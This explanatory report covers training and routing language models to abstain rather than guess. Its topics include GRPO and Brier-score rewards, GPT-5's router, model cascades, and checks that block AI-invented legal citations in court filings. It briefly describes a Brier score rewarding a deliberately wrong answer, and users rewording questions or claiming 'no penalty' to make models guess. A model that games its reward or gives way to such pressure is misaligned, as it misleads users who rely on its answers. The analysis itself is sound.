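
### Why a larger penalty may not raise the threshold

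A hospital could ask its supplier to train a model with a penalty of 9 for wrong answers, which should teach it to answer only when it is at least 90% confident. Che and colleagues show that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If a model already abstains often, a group of eight responses might contain seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The wrong answer then has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 9 or 1, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the penalty. A lone right answer among seven abstentions has an advantage of +2.65.

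The model therefore benefits from answering whenever it is right more than half the time, whatever penalty the developer chose. Che and colleagues confirmed this on real trivia questions with penalties of 1, 4 and 9, using a small decision component attached to a frozen model. The problem arises when the model answers less than about once per group. Versions of the algorithm that don't divide by the standard deviation keep the penalty, but the model can still collapse. The cancellation doesn't affect TruthRL because its penalty is already 1.

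### Training confidence and choosing the threshold later

Che and colleagues' own repair removes abstention from training. The model has to answer every question and report a confidence, c, from 0 to 1. It scores

1 − (y − c)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the Brier score, originally a measure for weather forecasts, and it is a proper scoring rule, so an honest report earns the most on average. If the model is right 70% of the time, reporting 70% earns 0.79, reporting 100% earns 0.70 and reporting 50% earns 0.75.

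Used alone, the Brier score can reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for its best attempt. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.79 on average if it reports 30% confidence, but it scores 1 if it gives an answer that is sure to be wrong and reports 0%. Che and colleagues therefore add a separate reward for right answers, and prove that the weight on this reward must be above 1 to favour accuracy in every case. With a weight of 2, the best attempt scores 1.39 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer still scores 1.

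They name Damani and colleagues' *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) as the closest earlier work. Its method, RLCR, also rewards a model for correct answers and uses a Brier score to train the confidence the model reports.

With both methods, whoever deploys the model decides after training how much confidence an answer needs, and ordinary code withholds answers that fall short. This matters because one model serves people with very different stakes. A quiz app can show every answer, while a veterinary service can withhold any with less than 90% confidence. With TruthRL, each threshold would require a separately trained model, and the supplier would have to know the stakes in advance.

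Developers could also train one model to follow a stated threshold. Pan and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which the user specifies a risk level t and an abstention earns 2t − 1, which sets the threshold at t. The method resembles the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues want in tests, but it keeps abstention as an action, so the collapse could presumably still occur.

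Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to report confidence on the same mix of questions that had made it stop answering. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of its confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05.

The results show that the model still answers questions after this kind of training, but not that its confidence is accurate enough for strict thresholds. An error of 0.22 is only slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by reporting 50% every time. Even a low average error doesn't establish that answers with a reported confidence of 99% are right 99% of the time, which is what a hospital would need to know. The researchers used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal state. They did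 not test confidence stated in words, and they cite evidence that stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness.

### Small models and short answers

The main experiments in these papers use open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and mostly short questions with a known answer. A training program can mark a short answer such as "Ngerulmud" right or wrong, but a page of medical advice may be partly right, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that three fixed outcomes suit long answers poorly. The marking is also imperfect. Pan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter judge model that had agreed with human annotators 82.3% of the time in an earlier check.

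Abstention may also affect some users more than others. Zhang and colleagues warn that models tend to know less about minority cultures and subjects in less common languages, so a reward tied to the model's ability could lead it to refuse questions about them more often. A wrong answer would be worse than a refusal, but people who ask these questions would get much less from the assistant than other users.

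There is little public evidence about which of these methods, if any, the leading laboratories use. Employees of Meta co-wrote the TruthRL paper, and employees of Alibaba co-wrote the one on search agents, so large developers are interested in the idea, but they may not train their products this way. Benchmark results don't settle the question either, because a score like Gemini 4 Carbon's doesn't show whether the model's abstentions come from a reward like TruthRL's, a trained confidence or something else.

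## GPT-5's router and model cascades: choosing who answers

An operator can change how often users receive guesses by changing which model gets each question, without retraining a model. OpenAI took control of that choice for most ChatGPT users in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 as a group of models with a router that chooses which one answers.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them in real time. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". After users reached their usage limit, a mini version of each model answered their questions. Paying users could bypass the router by selecting the reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 System Card*, the fast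 model succeeded GPT-4o and the reasoning model succeeded o3.

The published description gives the router no option to abstain or refer a question to a person. Every question went to a model, which then decided whether to answer.

Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of worse performance after GPT-5 launched, and that many people blamed the router. Many had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, but some of their questions were going to weaker, cheaper models.

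### What the router learned from

OpenAI trained the router continuously on several signals, including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. The first two can favour a model that guesses confidently.

The table assumes that users switch models after every abstention and after every wrong answer they notice. It applies this assumption to the SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini, which declined 63.2% of the questions, and o4-mini, which declined 2.6%. The comparison shows how the signal differs between a cautious model and one that guesses, although the router did not choose between these two models.

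| Share of wrong answers that users notice | Switches away from GPT-5-mini | Switches away from o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 10% |
| 50% | 74% | 41% |
| 100% | 84% | 79% |

The guesser looks better in every row. Even if users notice every error, the switching rate is the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly, so it measures only accuracy. If they miss some errors, the guesser gains a further advantage. Preference rates probably favor the guesser too, since Zhou and colleagues found that raters are biased against hedged replies.

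Training the router on measured correctness could offset any tendency to send more questions to the model that guesses more, if wrong answers were penalized more than abstentions. OpenAI doesn't say how it scored abstentions or how much weight each training signal had, and there is no public evidence that the router did favor that model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's, and that when GPT-5 was reasoning, its responses were about 80% less likely to contain one than o3's. These comparisons don't show how much the choice between the fast model and the reasoning model affected the error rate, because each uses a different baseline.

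### Estimating the stakes

A router that picks a model by difficulty can still treat a quiz question and a question about a drug dose the same way. To apply the answer threshold, it also needs an error penalty for each query, and users rarely supply one.

In September 2025 OpenAI began routing some ChatGPT messages according to their stakes, sending some sensitive ones, such as those suggesting acute distress, to a reasoning model even when the user had chosen a different model. Some users, particularly those who had picked GPT-4o, objected that this overrode their choice. OpenAI had planned from the start to merge the router's abilities into a single model, and it has since released newer flagship models, so ChatGPT may no longer work this way.

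False alarms are hard to avoid when high-stakes queries are rare. Suppose 100 queries in 10,000 are high-stakes, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the ordinary ones. It will flag 90 high-stakes queries and miss 10. It will also flag 495 ordinary queries, about 85% of all those flagged, and the people who sent them will see no reason for the change in how they were handled.

The missed queries often look ordinary. "What's the usual dose of prednisone per kilogram for a dog?" could come from a veterinary student or from an owner holding the tablets. A detector that picks the likelier explanation and applies its penalty will make serious mistakes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the question is for a quiz, with no penalty for a wrong answer, and a 10% chance that it is about a real dose, with a penalty of 9. The average penalty is 0.9, so the assistant should answer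 only if it is more than 47% sure. If it treated the question as a quiz, it would answer at any level of confidence. At a 50% chance of a real dose, the average penalty is 4.5 and the threshold is 82%. It would be better still to ask the user what the answer is for.

### From a draft to a decision

A cascade can use the penalty once it has a draft answer. Suppose a veterinary service sets L at 9 for dosing questions. A small model drafts an answer, and the system estimates the probability p that the draft is right. It then has three options, with these average scores:

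- release the draft: p − L(1 − p)
- escalate: q − L(1 − q) − h
- abstain: 0

Here q is the probability that the next answerer is right, and h is the cost of using it. The formula in the first section assumed a perfect reviewer, so q was 1. For a fallible one, releasing the draft beats escalating when

p > q − h / (1 + L).

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same rule in terms of costs. The table gives the best policy for L = 9 and h = 0.1.

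| Chance that the next answerer is right | Average score for escalating | Release the draft if p is above | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.8 | 98% | escalate |
| 95% | 0.4 | 94% | escalate |
| 90% | −0.1 | 90% | abstain |

A stronger model that is right 90% of the time is no use for these questions, even at a low price, because its answers would have to be right more than 91% of the time to be better than declining to answer. This assumes that the stronger model always answers. If it can also abstain, escalating to it is worth more.

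The relevant q is also the next answerer's accuracy on the questions that reach it, which are usually harder than average. A service that sets q to the stronger model's overall accuracy will escalate too much and abstain too little.

### Four ways to estimate confidence

The confidence estimates that need the least extra computation come from token probabilities. A model already assigns a probability to each token as it writes, so the system only has to take the average or the lowest of them. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested five such scores and several trained ones. Depending on the score and the benchmark, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 63% to 80% of the time, where 50% is chance. However, Shaikh notes that many commercial services provide token probabilities only after the model has finished, or not at all.

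A variant prompts a model to judge whether a finished answer is correct, then compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the estimated chance that the answer is correct is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

Repeated sampling measures whether a model gives the same answer each time, as in the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested. It works without access to token probabilities but requires extra calls, so Bouchard left it out of a study of ways to save money. Repeated sampling also misses any error that the model makes consistently.

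A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, because the system only has to ask for a number. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to decide whether texts contained particular kinds of error and to give probabilities for its verdicts. It was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts. Those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes, which a rule that escalated only verdicts below 90% would have let through. The study also tested five decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each. Four of them made only 10% to 30% of their errors at 90% confidence or higher.

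A developer can also train a separate predictor on answers already marked right or wrong. Shaikh trained one on running averages of three token-level signals from a small model as it wrote code. The predictor's ranking score was 0.51 near the start of the code, no better than chance, and rose to 0.76 by the end. A system that escalates early to save computation therefore acts on weaker evidence.

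A predictor's training target also affects how much a cascade gains. Bouchard trained two predictors on the same numerical summaries of each question and response, one to predict whether the current model was right and the other to predict how much the next model would improve on it. The predictor of improvement gave two-model cascades the largest gain of any score tested on three of the five benchmarks, but the smallest on MMLU. None of these experiments compares all four kinds of estimate on the same questions, so they don't establish which is best.

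### A small model, a larger one and a human expert

*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a cascade that could pass questions to a human expert as its last step. Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from two school science sets and two medical exams.

They compared stated confidence with the yes/no method, running each check either once or five times. A calibration step, fitted on 100 examples, converted the raw scores into probabilities. They then measured how much accuracy each cascade gained per unit of computing, compared with replacing the small model with the large one on every question. The table shows the difference when the large model did the checking; positive figures mean the cascade gained more accuracy per unit of computing.

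| Check by the larger model | ARC-Easy (science) | ARC-Challenge (science) | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, once | +39% | +3% | −4% | 0% |
| Stated confidence, five times | +50% | +11% | −9% | −3% |
| Yes/no probability, once | +118% | +38% | +6% | −4% |
| Yes/no probability, five times | +98% | +15% | −7% | +3% |

The standard errors are 9 to 16 points, so the medical results are indistinguishable from zero. Repeating the check did not reliably help. When the small model checked its own answers, no method produced a clear gain on any dataset.

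Fanconi and van der Schaar also ran the full system on 1,000 questions from each set. The system adjusted its thresholds as it ran, using the correct answers it received whenever it called the expert. Its total loss, which combined errors, computing costs and calls to the expert, was lower than that of either model alone on three sets, including school science questions. The cascade did no better than a single model on MedQA, whose US medical board questions are closer to those a hospital would want a cascade to handle. Fanconi and van der Schaar suggest that poor confidence estimates were the likely cause.

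The experiment simulated the expert by giving the system the correct answer every time it abstained, so the results don't measure what a real doctor would add.

The rule for calling the expert also has a weakness, because it depends on how precisely the system can estimate the probability that an answer is right, not on how low that probability is. The system releases the large model's answer even if it has only a 30% chance of being right, as long as that estimate is precise. The paper's loss function penalizes a call to the expert a tenth as much as an error, so, ignoring computing costs, the system should have sent the expert any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right.

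### When another model helps

Bouchard's results for cascades are more favourable, but they concern average accuracy within a budget. Errors carried no extra penalty, and the last model in the chain always answered. Bouchard selected cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing three, four or five models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never raised it by more than 0.43 points.

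Longer chains add so little because questions that defeat one model tend to defeat the next. Bouchard proves a formula for how much is gained by escalating the least confident answers instead of the same number at random. For two models, averaged over all escalation rates, the gain in accuracy is

a₁(1 − a₁)(R₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(R₂ − ½).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. R₁ is the chance that the first model's confidence score is higher on a question it gets right than on one it gets wrong. R₂ is the chance that the first model's score is higher on a question the second model gets right than on one the second model gets wrong. Suppose the models are right 60% and 80% of the time, and R₁ is 0.8. If R₂ is 0.6, the gain is 5.6 points. If R₂ is also 0.8, the gain falls to 2.4 points, because the questions with low scores are now hard for both models.

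Bouchard tested this with simulated confidence scores. When the scores separated the current model's right answers from its wrong ones very well (0.9) and reflected nothing else, adding a third model gained 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. When the scores stayed at 0.9 but mostly reflected difficulty shared by all the models, the third model no longer helped. With these scores, escalating the first stage's least confident answers did worse than escalating at random on a mathematics set and on SimpleQA.

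Shaikh counted the failures shared by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family on 257 automatically tested programming tasks. The small model failed 97 tasks, of which the larger model solved 54 and failed 43. The larger model was right on 81% of all tasks but only 56% of those the small model failed. Even if a system knew exactly when the small model would fail, and the larger model cost nothing to run, releasing the larger model's answer on those tasks would beat abstaining only if the penalty for an error were less than about 1.26 times the reward for a correct answer.

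Confident errors never reach the stronger model. In a simulation, Shaikh gave some of the small model's failures the same signals as its successes. As the share of disguised failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate from 47% to 37%. An operator who watched only the escalation rate might have concluded that the model was improving.

In the programming experiment, Shaikh's system could hand a task to the larger model partway through the small model's draft. It did so for 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the draft, and reached 74.7% accuracy while generating slightly fewer tokens than the small model working alone. But the real saving is smaller, because this comparison counts both models' tokens equally even though the larger model has nearly five times as many parameters. The test also covers only one benchmark and one pair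 of models.

Deferring more cases can lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested a cascade of decision models on 9,852 texts covering five types of error. They put the strongest model first, and it passed its least confident cases to weaker ones. On three types, the best cascades were 1.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than the strongest model alone. Accuracy peaked when the strongest model deferred 20% to 30% of cases, and declined at higher rates. For texts that contradicted themselves, every deferral rate they tried lowered accuracy.

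The result shows that an unsure model may still be the best one available. The same applies when the alternative is a person who is less accurate on those cases. The result does not mean that escalating to a stronger model is harmful, since these cascades passed questions from stronger models to weaker ones.

*Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) bases the routing decision on the expected improvement, which is the strong model's chance of being right minus the weak model's. It estimates this without graded answers, by taking the probability that the strong model disagrees with the weak model's answer and subtracting the probability that two separate answers from the strong model disagree with each other.

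Suppose the weak model answers "30 mg", and the strong model would give that answer 10% of the time. The first probability, that the two models disagree, is then 90%. If the strong model answers "5 mg" 85% of the time and something else the remaining 5%, two of its own answers will differ about 26% of the time, and the score is high, at 0.90 − 0.26 = 0.64. If its answers are instead spread evenly over ten doses, including 30 mg, two of them will differ 90% of the time and the score is zero. The strong model would also be guessing in that case, so there is no reason to call it.

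Noorani and colleagues compared this score with perfect knowledge of the weak model's chance of being right. When the system could escalate at most 40% of questions, the score led to higher accuracy, because knowing that the weak model is wrong doesn't reveal whether the strong one will be right. But the score is calculated as if the strong model's beliefs were true, so if both models consistently give the same wrong dose, it will favor releasing that dose. For high-stakes questions, an operator would need a check that doesn't depend on either model.

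### A routing score that rewards abstention

An operator could also use the cost of errors to decide which model receives the traffic in the first place. It would test each model on a sample of marked questions and score it as

right − L × wrong + abstained × (1 − h),

with each result as a share of all questions. The last term gives an abstention the value of passing the question to a perfect reviewer who costs h. The table is illustrative arithmetic using the two models' SimpleQA shares from the section on test scoring, and does not describe any working router.

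| Error penalty L | Reviewer's cost h | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Escalate everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no value in escalating) | 0.160 | 0.206 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.219 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 (no value in escalating) | −0.048 | −0.562 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.268 | −0.549 | 0.500 |

The first row shows plain accuracy, where the guessing model scores higher. With a penalty (L) of 1 and a review cost of 0.5, the abstaining model, GPT-5-mini, scores 0.268 and the guessing model scores −0.549. Even with L at zero, GPT-5-mini scores higher once an abstention is worth more than about 0.08 points. A router that used this score would send more traffic to a model because it abstained, while a router trained on when users switch models would tend to send it less.

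No provider is publicly known to allocate traffic or payment this way. OpenAI's use of measured correctness is a partial precedent, but the company hasn't published a penalty for errors or a credit for abstentions.

The last column shows that sending every question to the reviewer, or declining them all, beats both models in three of the four rows. That is the right conclusion if the reviewer is perfect, has time for every question and each review deducts only 0.5 points, because GPT-5-mini's answers on these hard questions were right only 43% of the time. But the score becomes a problem if an operator pays its suppliers by it, because a model that knew nothing and always abstained would earn 0.5 points per question.

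Subtracting the reviewer's value, 1 − h, from every outcome would fix the payment, so that a model that always abstains earns nothing. With L = 1 and h = 0.5, a right answer would earn 0.5 and a wrong one would lose 1.5. The models' ranking and the 75% threshold for answering would not change. GPT-5-mini's score would become −0.232, so its supplier would be better off declining every question of this kind.

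To avoid penalties, a supplier might still abstain too often, for example if it can't afford an occasional large loss. The forced-answer test suggested earlier for Gemini 4 Carbon would reveal this. At these settings, the model is too cautious if it correctly answers more than 75% of the questions it had declined.

### Users who try again

These calculations treat each query as separate, but a user who gets "I don't know" can reword the question. Suppose a service should decline a question but answers it for 5% of possible wordings. Someone who tries ten wordings has a 40% chance of getting an answer, if the results are independent. The confidence score for that answer is also likely to be too high, since the other wordings scored below the threshold.

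A user's wording can also make the system less cautious. An owner might say that the dose is only for a quiz, which would lower the estimated penalty, or tell the assistant to guess. On SimpleQA, telling GPT-5-mini that wrong answers carried no penalty was enough to make it answer nearly every question, mostly wrongly.

The service can reduce this by treating rewordings as a single question. It could keep the highest penalty it has estimated during the conversation and average its confidence over all the wordings. When it abstains, it could also offer a next step, such as a question about the dog's weight or a call to the vet on duty, so the owner has less reason to keep trying. It can't stop her from asking another company's chatbot the same question.

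## Legal citations: blocking authorities that cannot be verified

A legal citation is easier to check than most of what a model writes, because courts publish their decisions and software can look them up. A system can therefore withhold a false citation without estimating the model's confidence.

*Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court, made the problem widely known in June 2023. The claimant's lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the opinions that ChatGPT had also made up. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, records a $5,000 penalty against the two lawyers and their firm.

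### Invented cases in court filings

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from an AI tool. His list had 1,455 entries in mid-May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the US, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Vaquill counted 885 US entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

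The list leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and includes cases that ended with a warning. Its total will also keep rising even if the problem shrinks. The problem may already be shrinking. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's finding that the number of such cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. In the UK, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October.

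The largest sum Vaquill found in a US case involving a lawyer is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon family's dispute over a winery. That is a $15,500 penalty plus $94,704.38 in costs and fees, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that the judge also dismissed the case. Most lawyers pay far less, and Vaquill puts the median at $3,000.

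Newer models still produce false citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested 92 legal drafting prompts on eight models that were each ChatGPT's free default at some point between 2023 and 2025. It counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or had a different name. About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.2% from the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o and 6.6% from GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. Kalai and colleagues' work on facts that rarely appear in training data suggests that obscure cases would be harder to get right.

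If errors are independent, a filing with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the lowest of these rates, and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate. A single false citation can lead to a penalty, while a lawyer who gets no citation only has to search longer. The error penalty L is therefore high compared with the harm from abstaining.

### Four checks

Lawyers identify a US case by its name and its place in a reporter, a series of volumes that collects court opinions. *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338, for example, begins on page 1338 of volume 15 of the Federal Reporter's third series. A citation gate can run four checks on each reference before the user sees it.

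| Check | What performs it | How it can go wrong | What the user should see when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | A lookup in CourtListener, Westlaw or Lexis | The database lacks a real case | "No matching case found", with a list of the databases searched |
| The quotation matches | A text comparison with the opinion | Brackets, omissions or scanning errors hide a true match | The closest passage in the opinion |
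| The authority supports the point | A language model that reads the opinion | The model misses a subtle misstatement or rejects a fair reading | The relevant passages, with a request for a lawyer to decide |
| The authority is still good law | A citator such as KeyCite or Shepard's | The warning concerns a different point in the same case | The later decision and the point it affects |

CourtListener is a free database of US court opinions run by a nonprofit, while Westlaw and Lexis charge for access. The first check has to compare the case name as well as the citation number. Liu and colleagues give the example "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338", which combines a false name with the number of the *Cinel* case. A lookup by number alone would find a real opinion and accept the citation.

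The fourth check requires a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. Westlaw's is KeyCite and Lexis's is Shepard's. CourtListener has no information on whether a decision is still good law, so a gate that relied on it alone could run only the first three checks.

Liu and colleagues tested how well AI systems perform most of these checks, but not the fourth. They took excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added case summaries written by language models. The best system, a GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases and the web, found 82.8% of the errors, but only 47.6% of the passages it flagged contained errors.

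The agent found most of the invented cases and mismatched names. It caught 84.0% of the misstated holdings (what the courts decided) and 82.6% of the altered quotations. The researchers had altered each quotation by swapping one or two words for synonyms, so ordinary code could catch all of these changes if it had the full text of the opinion. A language model is better reserved for the third check, which a text comparison can't settle. The agent caught only 18.2% of the wrong page references, because free databases lack the official page numbers.

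Suppose a firm runs 1,000 citations through the third check, and 50 of them misstate the case. If the model catches 84% of the misstatements and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound citations, it stops 42 misstatements and 95 sound citations. Coverage is 86%, and selective risk falls from 5% to 0.9%. The chance that a filing with 20 citations contains at least one misstatement falls from 64% to 17%, which is still too high for a lawyer to file without reading the cases.

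The agent also reached its limit of 30 steps in 36.7% of excerpts, although a typical excerpt had only two citations. Reaching this limit accounted for a quarter of the errors it missed. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations. A gate should withhold any citation it has not finished checking, or long filings will get the least protection.

### An invented case and a misused one

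*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented decisions in *Mata*, fails the first check because no such case exists. The second and third checks must take the opinion's text from the database, so they have nothing to compare. If they had accepted the copy that ChatGPT wrote for the lawyers, the quotations would have matched and the supposed opinion might well have supported the argument. The fourth check would find no later criticism of *Varghese*, which poorly designed software could treat as a clean record.

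The gate should withhold both the citation to *Varghese* and the sentence that relied on it. In the winery case, one of the lawyers removed the false cases after his opponents pointed them out, but left in the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. According to Vaquill, the court called this a coverup rather than a correction.

Liu and colleagues describe a court motion that cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a 2007 decision of a Pennsylvania appeal court, for the rule that someone suing over a damaging statement must show its precise content and origin. The case is real, so the citation passes the first check, but the opinion doesn't discuss that subject. The second check has nothing to test because the motion didn't put the rule in quotation marks. In the third, a model reads the opinion and should report that nothing in it supports the rule. The fourth doesn't help because a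 case can be good law without being relevant to the rule it is cited for.

At the GPT-5 agent's rate, the third check would miss about one in six such misstatements. The user would then see a false claim that had passed all four checks and might trust it more than an unchecked claim, a form of automation bias.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models cite real sources for claims the sources don't support. It asked models questions on law, research, medicine and coding, each with two follow-up questions, and instructed them to cite a source for each factual claim. For all but the coding questions, a second AI system looked up each source and judged whether it existed and supported the claim.

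The table shows the results for research questions. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because a claim with no valid source also counts as unsupported.

| Model | Source missing or wrong | Claim unsupported | Unsupported, among claims with a valid source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 24% |
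| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 64% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 48% |

A gate that ran only the first check, even perfectly, would therefore release answers from Claude Opus 4.5 in which about a quarter of the claims were unsupported, even with web search. For GPT-5.2, the figure would be nearly half. These rates are high partly because the models could not open PDF files from their search results, and many research papers are mainly available as PDFs. The marking was also strict, counting partially supported claims as unsupported.

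Web search helped much less with legal questions. The share of claims that failed either test fell from 44.8% to 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 but rose slightly for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, from 33.5% to 35.6%. Fan and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of failure for law, but report that unsupported content was far more common than missing sources in every subject. The newest models they tested date from December 2025, so current models may do better.

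Court records give a different impression. LawDistrict, a company, analysed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). The difference may arise because an opponent can discover an invented case with a quick search but has to read the opinion to find a misstated holding. Judges may also count the two kinds of error differently. In a New York case that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) describes, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 for invented citations. It did not count citations that misstated holdings, although it called them "grossly misleading".

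On research questions, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers in the same conversation. A gate should therefore check every answer and delete rejected citations from the text the model sees, so it doesn't copy them.

Some legal errors would pass all four checks. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out multi-step legal tasks, includes errors such as leaving out an exception to a rule. An answer could cite the right case and quote it accurately but still mislead a client by omitting an exception that applies to her.

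### Commercial research tools

Legal publishers sell AI tools that search a database and write answers from the documents they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. The companies had advertised that retrieval avoided hallucinations or made legal citations free of them. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the test questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database.

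Magesh and Surani counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests that the second error may be worse than an invented case, because the user sees a real authority and may not read it. In one example, a Westlaw tool made up a statement and attributed it to the federal bankruptcy rules.

These measurements are more than two years old, and the products have probably changed since. *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (beSpacific, 2026) reports Charlotin's finding that most of the main vendors overclaimed about hallucination in their marketing and later backed down, at least implicitly.

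Lawyers who use specialist tools still submit errors to courts. Of the US entries involving lawyers, 117 name a tool. By Vaquill's count, about 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. In April 2026, after a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, a federal appeal court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The entries don't show how often each tool makes mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings it helped to produce.

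Advertising does not reliably show whether a product blocks an unverified citation, adds a warning or shows it unchanged. Some tools work only on finished documents. Charlotin's own product, PelAIkan, checks the references in a document and reports the results, but the user can still read and file the false ones. A law firm can test a product by giving it a draft with planted errors, including a real case with a misstated holding. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies use their test set in a similar way before buying a tool.

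### What courts expect of lawyers

A lawyer is responsible for a citation whatever tool supplied it. In US federal courts, this duty comes from Rule 11, which covers anything a lawyer signs and files. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, the defendant's lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases did not exist. According to The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the judge said that citing cases in a filing without reading them would have broken Rule 11 even if she had fully believed his explanation. His client lost by default, and in October 2026 the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59.

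Asking the model to correct itself does not satisfy the duty either. In a Louisiana case, a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

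Professional rules on competence lead to the same result. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, but managers at law firms must set clear policies on AI. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) reports that a federal court in Washington state fined a lawyer $3,000 for what it called "blind trust" in AI programs, relying on the local bar's guidance on competent use of technology.

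Courts disagree about whether lawyers should also have to certify that they have checked their citations. One state has amended its court rules to require filings to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided not to. The federal appeal court for the western states imposed one for two years on a single firm whose lawyers had filed false citations. It also told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and their opponents immediately and disclose the error's source.

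A firm's policy doesn't help if each reviewer assumes that someone else has read the cases. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois firm that required lawyers to check AI output meticulously. A partner used ChatGPT for a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer did not consider reading the cases part of his final review. He argued that only one of the 58 cases was false, but his opponents found 14 places where a case did not support the point it was cited for. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000.

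### What a strict gate costs

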